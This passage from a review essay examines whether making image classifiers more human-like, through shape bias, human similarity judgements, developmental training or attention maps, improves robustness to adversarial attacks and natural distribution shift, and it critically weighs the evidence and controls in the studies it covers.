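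One of the networks they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the standard test digits under any change within the limit. On the program's images, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The guarantee held, but for many of these images the guaranteed answer was wrong.

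This is excessive invariance, and adversarial training increased it. When changes were limited to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits that people now put in a different class. A network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

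This problem is easy to find in digits because a limit of 0.4 allows large changes. The usual limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in photographs once networks became robust enough. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a related failure in photographs, with large and clearly visible changes. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept its correct answers on all the altered images, while the accuracy of a separate recognition program, standing in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. Adversarial training did not help. A pilot with people gave similar results but had only five participants.

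### Agreeing with people and weighting cues as they do

"Meeting the human standard" could mean agreeing with people about which images show the same class, or weighting shape, texture and colour as people do. The definition of an adversarial example requires only agreement about classes.

As with other changes that preserve the label, researchers need to know only that people still see a cat in the altered photograph, not how they recognise it. A network that identified cats entirely by fur could withstand the attack if it relied on features of the fur that small pixel changes cannot disturb.

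Cue weighting matters when cues conflict, as in the picture of a cat with elephant skin. Repainting the cat changes many pixels by far more than the usual limit of 8 steps. A network could therefore resist every attack within that limit and still classify the picture as an elephant.

A network that agreed with people on every possible image would also agree with them on the cue-conflict images, so it would have a shape bias of about 0.96. But complete agreement requires much more than resistance to small changes, and a developer who needs only that resistance has no reason to start from the shape-bias score.

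### What adversarial training does to shape bias

The two could still occur together in practice, if networks that learn to withstand attacks also come to weight cues as people do. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in a 2021 study that included five ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training. Although no one had trained these networks to prefer shape, their shape bias rose with every increase in training strength and ended up higher than in nearly all the other models.

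This fits the explanation that robustness causes shape bias, not the reverse, since small pixel changes easily disrupt fine texture but hardly move an outline. The change may be superficial, though, because adversarial training barely altered the anagram scores that Doshi and colleagues measured.

The same five networks coped worse with other kinds of damage. The stronger their adversarial training, the more their performance fell when images were randomly degraded, and rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. (The rise and fall in performance that Gavrikov and Keuper found among such networks is consistent with this.) People, whose judgement defines an attack, still recognise an overturned chair as a chair, but rotation changes most of the pixels, so it lies far outside the limit used in training. The networks had learned to classify images very close to each training photograph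 as people do, but this did not extend to other changes that don't stop people recognising an object.

### Human-like scores and attack across 144 models

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether models that resemble people are harder to attack, in a much larger comparison of 144 models scored on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural ones compare its decisions with people's, and engineering ones mostly measure accuracy on ordinary or distorted images. The researchers averaged each model's scores within each group and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explained.

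| Average score | Limit 0.25/255 (%) | Limit 0.5/255 (%) | Limit 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Behavioural similarity to people explained at most 6% of the variation, and none of it at the largest limit. At the two larger limits, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy.

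Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness than the averages did. Among the engineering scores, the strongest positive correlations at the largest limit were for naming the shape in cue-conflict images and for Hermann and colleagues' shape-bias score. Hoak and colleagues conclude that models that classify by shape, as people do, will be more robust to attack.

The correlation alone doesn't establish that conclusion, and the sample makes it doubtful. Some of the 144 models had undergone adversarial training, which raises both shape bias and robustness to attack. A few such models could produce the correlation even if shape bias contributed nothing to robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest that this may have happened, because among their ResNet-50s without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on pictures in other media. Hoak and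 colleagues also found that the robust models had similar profiles across the benchmarks, which they take as a sign that particular kinds of alignment bring robustness, but a shared training method could produce the same similarity.

The neural benchmark that correlated most strongly with robustness at the largest perturbation limit measures how closely a model matches an early visual area's responses to natural textures. The more robust models therefore processed texture more like the brain does, which a simple preference for shape would not predict.

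The attacks were also very weak. Hoak and colleagues kept the limits low on purpose, so that ordinary models would retain enough accuracy to compare. Tests of robust ImageNet classifiers allow larger changes, such as the 4/255 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). One network listed there, which had been hardened against attack, classified 75.0% of ordinary photographs correctly and 53.6% under attack. The correlations at 1/255 may not hold for attacks of that strength. (The sample also lacks seven networks with a simulated visual cortex, which the attack software could not test properly.)

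### People are slightly susceptible too

Human vision is a good standard for these attacks only if people withstand them. They mostly do, but not perfectly.

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some photographs had been altered by up to 32 steps to mislead ten networks at once. People made more errors on these than on the originals. They also made more errors on these than on photographs with the same alterations applied upside down, so loss of image quality cannot explain the whole effect.

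In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance, but with unlimited time they generally saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections may protect people who have time to look. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to attacks designed for a brain, and attacks designed for single-pass networks may not carry over.

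Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Even with changes of 2 steps, people chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. In one experiment, they made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images. When asked to name what a picture showed, people made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

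The same study offers some evidence that shape matters. People judged images altered using a transformer to be more like the intended class than images altered using a convolutional network, and the transformer had the higher shape bias (46.9% against 41.7%). But the comparison covers only two networks, which also differ in design. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested the two kinds of alteration separately, the effects on people did not differ significantly.

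Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people share any of these responses. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to a wide range of adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement fell to near chance with tighter controls on the images and the answer options, and that people seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against such guessing by asking two different questions about the same pair of images. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the less distorted picture.

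The effect on people is much larger when the alterations come from an adversarially trained network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that such alterations could shift people's answers towards a chosen class, while those from a standard network did not. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring networks closer to people's judgements of class, because misleading a robust network more often requires a change that people can see. Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise is consistent with this. Neither result shows that the networks weight shape and texture as people do.

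### The limit of human accuracy

If attacks on robust networks change what people see, some of the networks' apparent errors are not errors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their best network, a record at the time, correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary photographs and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. From many smaller training runs, they predicted that larger networks and more data would raise robust accuracy to about 90% at most. Reaching human performance this way would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

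The researchers then had three people and GPT-4 try to classify the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their network. They called an image valid if two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

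The three people got about 64% of the 2,629 images right. If they had also got every image right that the network did, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. With the invalid images removed, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The network is still about 17 percentage points behind, a smaller gap than if human accuracy were assumed to be 100%.

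The human figures are rough because all three viewers belonged to the research team, and people would probably have mislabeled some of the images that the network got right. The attack was aimed at the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The match with the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence, since a different network would have produced different altered images.

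Later evidence on the 8/255 limit is weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience misclassified two attacked images in the same way as the model, but the demonstration was informal and offered only a short list of possible answers. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that observers detected alterations at 8/255 more than 80% of the time. However, a person can notice that a cat photograph looks odd and still see a cat, so this finding does not show that observers saw a different class.

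People also clearly outperform models against some attacks that make large, visible changes to images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified images covered with geometric masks, in a version of the attack that had been among the most effective against some models. They had no time limit and chose from ten distinct classes, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level.

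Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that produce only valid ones. Either change would bring the test closer to the human standard that the fixed limit was meant to represent. But both changes would require new human judgements as networks improve, because an attack produces different images for each network.

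## Other ways of learning from human vision

A preference for shape is only one feature of human vision, and it may be the wrong one to copy. People also group cats with horses rather than teapots, attend to an animal's face more than its flank, and begin learning to see with blurry vision. Researchers have built each of these features into networks, and most report better robustness of some kind.

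Such a gain might come from the component based on human vision or only from the extra training. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization helped by varying the training images, and a method that borrows from human vision could also help for reasons unrelated to human vision. The most informative comparison is with a network trained the same way but without the human-based component.

### Odd one out

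A network turns each picture into a list of numbers before it names the object, and two pictures count as similar if their lists are close. Training on category labels teaches the network to separate tabby cats from everything else, but doesn't require it to place tabbies nearer to other cats than to raccoons. A dataset called THINGS records which objects people judge to be similar. On each trial, a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. THINGS holds 4.7 million of these answers from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects.

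Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used the answers to rearrange the lists of finished networks. They left each network alone and learned a single linear transformation of its output, Wx + b, where x is the list for one picture. If S_ab is the similarity of pictures a and b after the transformation, the modelled probability that people pick c as the odd one out is

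exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Training adjusts W and b to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

On its own, this made the networks more human-like but much worse at learning new categories. The table gives the results for one version of CLIP. The third column is its average accuracy after seeing five labelled examples per category, and the last column is its score for spotting pictures that don't belong to a given class.

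| Transformation | Agreement with people on the odd one out (%) | Accuracy from five examples (%) | Anomaly detection (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.71 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Human judgements only | 60.13 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
| Human judgements, neighbours preserved | 60.05 | 69.9 | 95.2 |

The human judgements mostly concern broad groups. They can train a network to represent a spaniel as more like a horse than like a teapot, but they contain little about how spaniels differ from terriers. The first transformation removed much of the network's existing information about such fine distinctions, and only 12% of pictures kept the same nearest neighbour. The second transformation, called gLocal, also penalises changes to which pictures lie close together, and 76% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

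The two transformed networks match human judgements almost equally well but differ by 22 points in accuracy, so agreement with people does not by itself ensure high accuracy. The better network needed both the human grouping and the detailed information it had learned independently of the human judgements.

To check whether the human answers mattered, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers chosen to differ from people's. This either left the networks unchanged or substantially damaged them, so the benefit did not come from the penalty terms alone. But this is a weak test of whether human judgments are needed, because a dictionary that classes cats and horses as animals might supply much of the same information without anyone judging a photograph. The team cites other work in which category hierarchies helped.

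Most of these tests measure how fast a network learns rather than how robust it is. The exceptions take the examples and the test pictures from different subcategories of the same broad class, which is a form of natural shift. On one of these, CLIP's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Networks trained only on ImageNet also improved on such tests but gained almost nothing on the other few-example tasks.

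### AligNet

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole networks and tested robustness more directly. Its method, AligNet, works in stages because 1,854 objects are too few to retrain a large network on. Fine-tuning networks directly on THINGS nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example.

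The researchers started with a large SigLIP model as the teacher. A linear transformation raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7%, which is below 100% because people disagree with one another. They then used the teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters and judge 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each triplet, with a penalty for large changes to the networks' original weights.

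An ordinary vision transformer placed pictures of lizards near those of some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. After retraining with AligNet, it placed the lizards closer to other animals. The method can therefore correct some errors that come from texture without explicitly training the network to prefer shape.

AligNet's effect on robustness depended on the test. Accuracy rose most on ImageNet-A, by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5 points for one network. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. These are called natural adversarial examples, but they were not altered to fool a network, so they test robustness to natural shift rather than to attack. Gains were much smaller on the corruptions of ImageNet-C (1.8 points) and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects (1.4 points), and the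 SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. On these ImageNet variants, AligNet made little difference to SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, or made it worse. The team thinks AligNet gives networks clearer concepts but does not help when corruption or artistic style caused the mistake.

One of the paper's tables can make the gain look much larger. It lists 34.3% on ImageNet-C for an ordinary vision transformer and 72.3% for one with AligNet. But the first figure comes from another team's survey, and a 38-point jump is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 1.8 in the paper's own before-and-after comparison. The claim that AligNet matches leading robustness methods rests on the same table, mainly on a comparison with adversarial training, which is designed to resist small pixel changes, not to recognise odd photographs.

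The team included a good control for the effect of human judgements by repeating the whole procedure with the original SigLIP as teacher, without fitting it to those judgements. Most of the improvement in learning from one example remained, so it came from copying a strong teacher. The human-fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. However, the gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are relative to the untreated networks, so they mix the effects of human judgements and a strong teacher.

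People's judgements may have contributed more on one kind of natural shift. In the BREEDS tests, a network learns "dog" from, say, Dalmatians and schnauzers and must then recognise poodles. Every network improved on these tests, including the teacher, which is unlikely to have gained from copying its own original knowledge. A network that started from random numbers and trained only on AligNet's triplets also did about as well as the others on two of the four BREEDS tests. When learning ImageNet from one example, however, it reached only 27%, against 56% for a SigLIP of the same size. Human similarity judgements seem to teach a network which kinds of thing belong together, and the BREEDS tests require that knowledge.

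AligNet also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. On triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between 0 and 0.2 to about 0.5. That could make a network's uncertainty easier for a supervisor to understand, although the network doesn't necessarily make mistakes on the pictures that people hesitate over.

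Muttenthaler and colleagues think perfect alignment with people may not always be desirable in a technical system. They describe human judgement as "full of flaws", and judgements of similarity depend on context and may vary between individuals and cultures.

A network doesn't have to resemble people to learn quickly, either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that both high and low alignment with people can help a network learn from few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite the work for its finding on high alignment, that highly aligned models were more robust on such tasks even without specific training to be human-like. If models with low alignment can also do well, then human-like organisation is one good way among others to arrange what a network has learned.

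### A childhood for networks

Lu and colleagues copied the order in which human eyesight develops, rather than adults' judgements of how similar objects are. They were partly motivated by children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgery. These children probably missed part of the slow improvement in eyesight that other infants go through.

In the developmental visual diet, each pass through the training images stands for a fixed number of months in a child's life, between one and four in the main versions. Blur follows measurements of how sharply people see at each age. Colour starts at grey and fades in. For contrast, a program splits each picture into waves of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes all those weaker than a threshold. At age t in months, the threshold is

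P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how severe the early restriction is and how fast it lifts. At the end, the researchers test the network on full-quality pictures.

Shape bias can rise substantially without lowering ordinary accuracy. A mild version of the diet raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to 0.70 and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.83, close to the human level, but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

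Lu and colleagues trained networks on each component separately and in combination. Contrast turned out to matter much more than blur, which much of the earlier work of this kind had used alone.

| Part of the diet | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast also contributed most to robustness. Blur and colour helped against some blurs and JPEG compression but hardly at all against noise or weather. According to Wolff and colleagues, Jang and Tong (2024) slightly raised error consistency with humans by training on blurred pictures, but it stayed well below 0.2.

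The diet did better than stylization on IllusionBench, which a network can't pass merely by ignoring texture. In each image, the elements of a natural scene form a large abstract shape, and the score is how often the network names that shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named it 8.7% of the time, one trained on stylized images 14.3%, and one trained on the strongest version of the diet 36.2%. General-purpose systems from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 12% and 21%, even though the researchers had told them to look for the shape. This fits the defence that earlier shape-biased networks never really learned to see shape, since networks trained on the diet seem to have learned more of it and are also more robust.

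Across 16 kinds of image corruption, their accuracy at high severities was about twice the ordinary network's for noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as high for defects such as JPEG compression and pixelation. The table shows accuracy under three attacks at the strongest level tested.

| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Visual diet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, equal change to every pixel | 17 | 40 |
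| One step, larger change where it matters more | 13 | 32 |
| Repeated small steps | 11 | 39 |

Lu and colleagues also report resistance to "black-box attacks", but these add random noise without searching for a weakness, so they count as corruptions. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks like those in the table. The diet did better than adversarial training against random noise and most kinds of natural corruption, and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

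The most useful control keeps every image setting from the diet but shuffles the ages, so the network might see images as a toddler would, then as an adult, then as a newborn. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the correct order had a markedly higher shape bias than the shuffled one, so the order matters, at least for shape bias. For robustness to corruption and attack, the main comparisons are with ordinary and adversarial training, and neither separates the effect of following human visual development from the effect of training on varied degraded images.

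Augmentation could explain much of the robustness. The diet trains networks on blurred pictures, so their robustness to blur is expected. JPEG compression works partly by discarding weak waves, much as the contrast filter does, and the largest gains were in the group of defects that includes JPEG compression. Noise is a better test because the diet adds none. But a network trained early on without weak, fine waves may have become less sensitive to them, and random noise adds many such waves. This invariance would be useful, but the network could have it without recognising whole shapes.

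### Where people look

Another approach is to train networks using data on which parts of a picture people use. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with human data and found that the more accurate ones had less human-like strategies for recognising objects. They report that their training method, the neural harmonizer, made networks both more human-like and more accurate.

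The human data for training come from ClickMe, a project that collected maps of the parts of an object that help people recognise it. The maps highlight an animal's face, a car's front end and wheels, and a plane's cockpit and wings. They cover nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

A network's own map shows how strongly its answer would respond to a small change at each pixel. This response is the gradient. The harmonizer compares the two maps at several levels of coarseness and adds their difference to the usual training error:

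total error = classification error + λ × Σ (difference between the two maps at each level)

plus a standard penalty on large internal numbers. A larger λ makes the network follow the human maps more closely. The maps give a location and not a cue. A network that attends to a monkey's face can still recognise it by the fur there.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether harmonizing networks helps against attack. They compared 265 existing networks with 14 harmonized ones and four adversarially trained ones on 1,000 photographs. Their main score, perturbation tolerance, is the average size of the smallest change to a photograph they could find that altered a network's answer. A harmonized ResNet-50 scored 14.69 and an adversarially trained one 23.95, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs.

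A network can score highly on tolerance to attacks without human-like attention. Tolerance rose with ordinary accuracy across the networks (correlation 0.70). The most accurate, a giant vision transformer, rivalled the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, even though attacks on it tended slightly to avoid the parts of images that people find important.

Linsley and colleagues regard that as a weakness. They want successful attacks to alter the monkey's face rather than the background, because people would notice changes to the face and might be misled as well. The harmonized networks did best by this standard. But the score measures how much the attacks overlap with ClickMe maps, not whether people misread the attacked pictures. The overlap is also close to what the method trains for, since harmonizing moves a network's gradients towards the human maps and the attack uses those gradients to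 choose which pixels to change.

As controls, the team trained four of the architectures without the harmonizer's extra term. This isolates the effect of the maps from the rest of the training recipe, but any other signal that points a network at the object might have the same effect. To test this, one could train on outlines drawn by a program, or on a blob in the middle of each picture, and see how much of the gain remains.

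### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello and colleagues (2020) built networks, called VOneNets, whose first stage simulates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. An ordinary network then classifies the result. The simulated cells respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and angles, with some random variation, as real neurons do. Training does not change these cells. Early results suggested that the networks were more robust to attack.

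Those results may be too favourable. Many attacks follow the gradient to find the pixel changes that do the most damage. If something in the network makes the gradient uninformative, the attack fails even though damaging changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a defence look stronger than it is. The standard safeguard, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients.

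Hoak and colleagues left all seven VOneNets out of their comparison of 144 models because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness. The VOneNets could still be robust, since AutoAttack produced no score for them. But any robustness may not come from their cortical filters, because VOneNets also add random noise, which can protect a network whatever filters come first. A fair control would keep the noise and replace the filters.

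The same doubt applies to the other two results on adversarial attacks. All three attacks in the table for the visual diet follow gradients, as does the one Linsley and colleagues used. Their attack took only three steps, which makes it more likely to miss the smallest damaging change. Gradient masking seems less of a risk with the diet, which leaves an ordinary network after training, than with the harmonizer, which is designed to reshape the gradients.

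### A narrower band of detail

People rely on a limited range of spatial frequencies, meaning detail that is neither too coarse nor too fine. According to Wolff and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) found that networks are sensitive to a much wider range and proposed that narrowing it should make them more robust.

There is little evidence for that proposal. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of 48 networks, the width of the range explained little of the variation in results. Wolff and colleagues describe their finding as in line with the proposal, but blurring the test images made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like while lowering its accuracy on altered images. This supports a narrow band as a model of human vision but is, if anything, evidence against it as a source of robustness to corruption. Training a network with a narrow band from the start could give a different result.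 The natural control would be a network that loses as much information from another part of the range.

### Adding knowledge and removing detail

Similarity judgements and attention maps give a network information that category labels leave out, about which things belong together and where in the picture the evidence is. They are closer to extra labels than to cue weights, and a network can use them while relying on whatever mixture of shape and texture works. The visual diet, the simulated cortex and the narrow band instead withhold part of the picture. The diet does so only for a time, which may be why its mild version did not reduce accuracy, whereas a permanent filter also removes detail that the network could have used.

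A preference for shape over texture determines what a network should answer when the two cues point to different classes. It neither adds nor removes information, and such conflicts are rare in real photographs, so it is an odd way to seek general robustness. That alone makes the other human traits more promising.

The gains that remain after a control are small or concern something other than robustness. Human judgements gave AligNet's networks a slight advantage in learning from one example, and gLocal's benefits disappeared when the answers did not come from humans. Presenting the visual diet in the correct order increased shape bias. The BREEDS results are the best sign that human knowledge itself improved robustness to natural shift, though they lack a comparison with an unaligned teacher. Networks trained on the visual diet had the largest gains in robustness to corruption and attack,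 but the explanation for those gains is the least certain. Testing the shuffled version on the same noise, and both versions with AutoAttack, would show how much of the improvement depends on the order of the diet.
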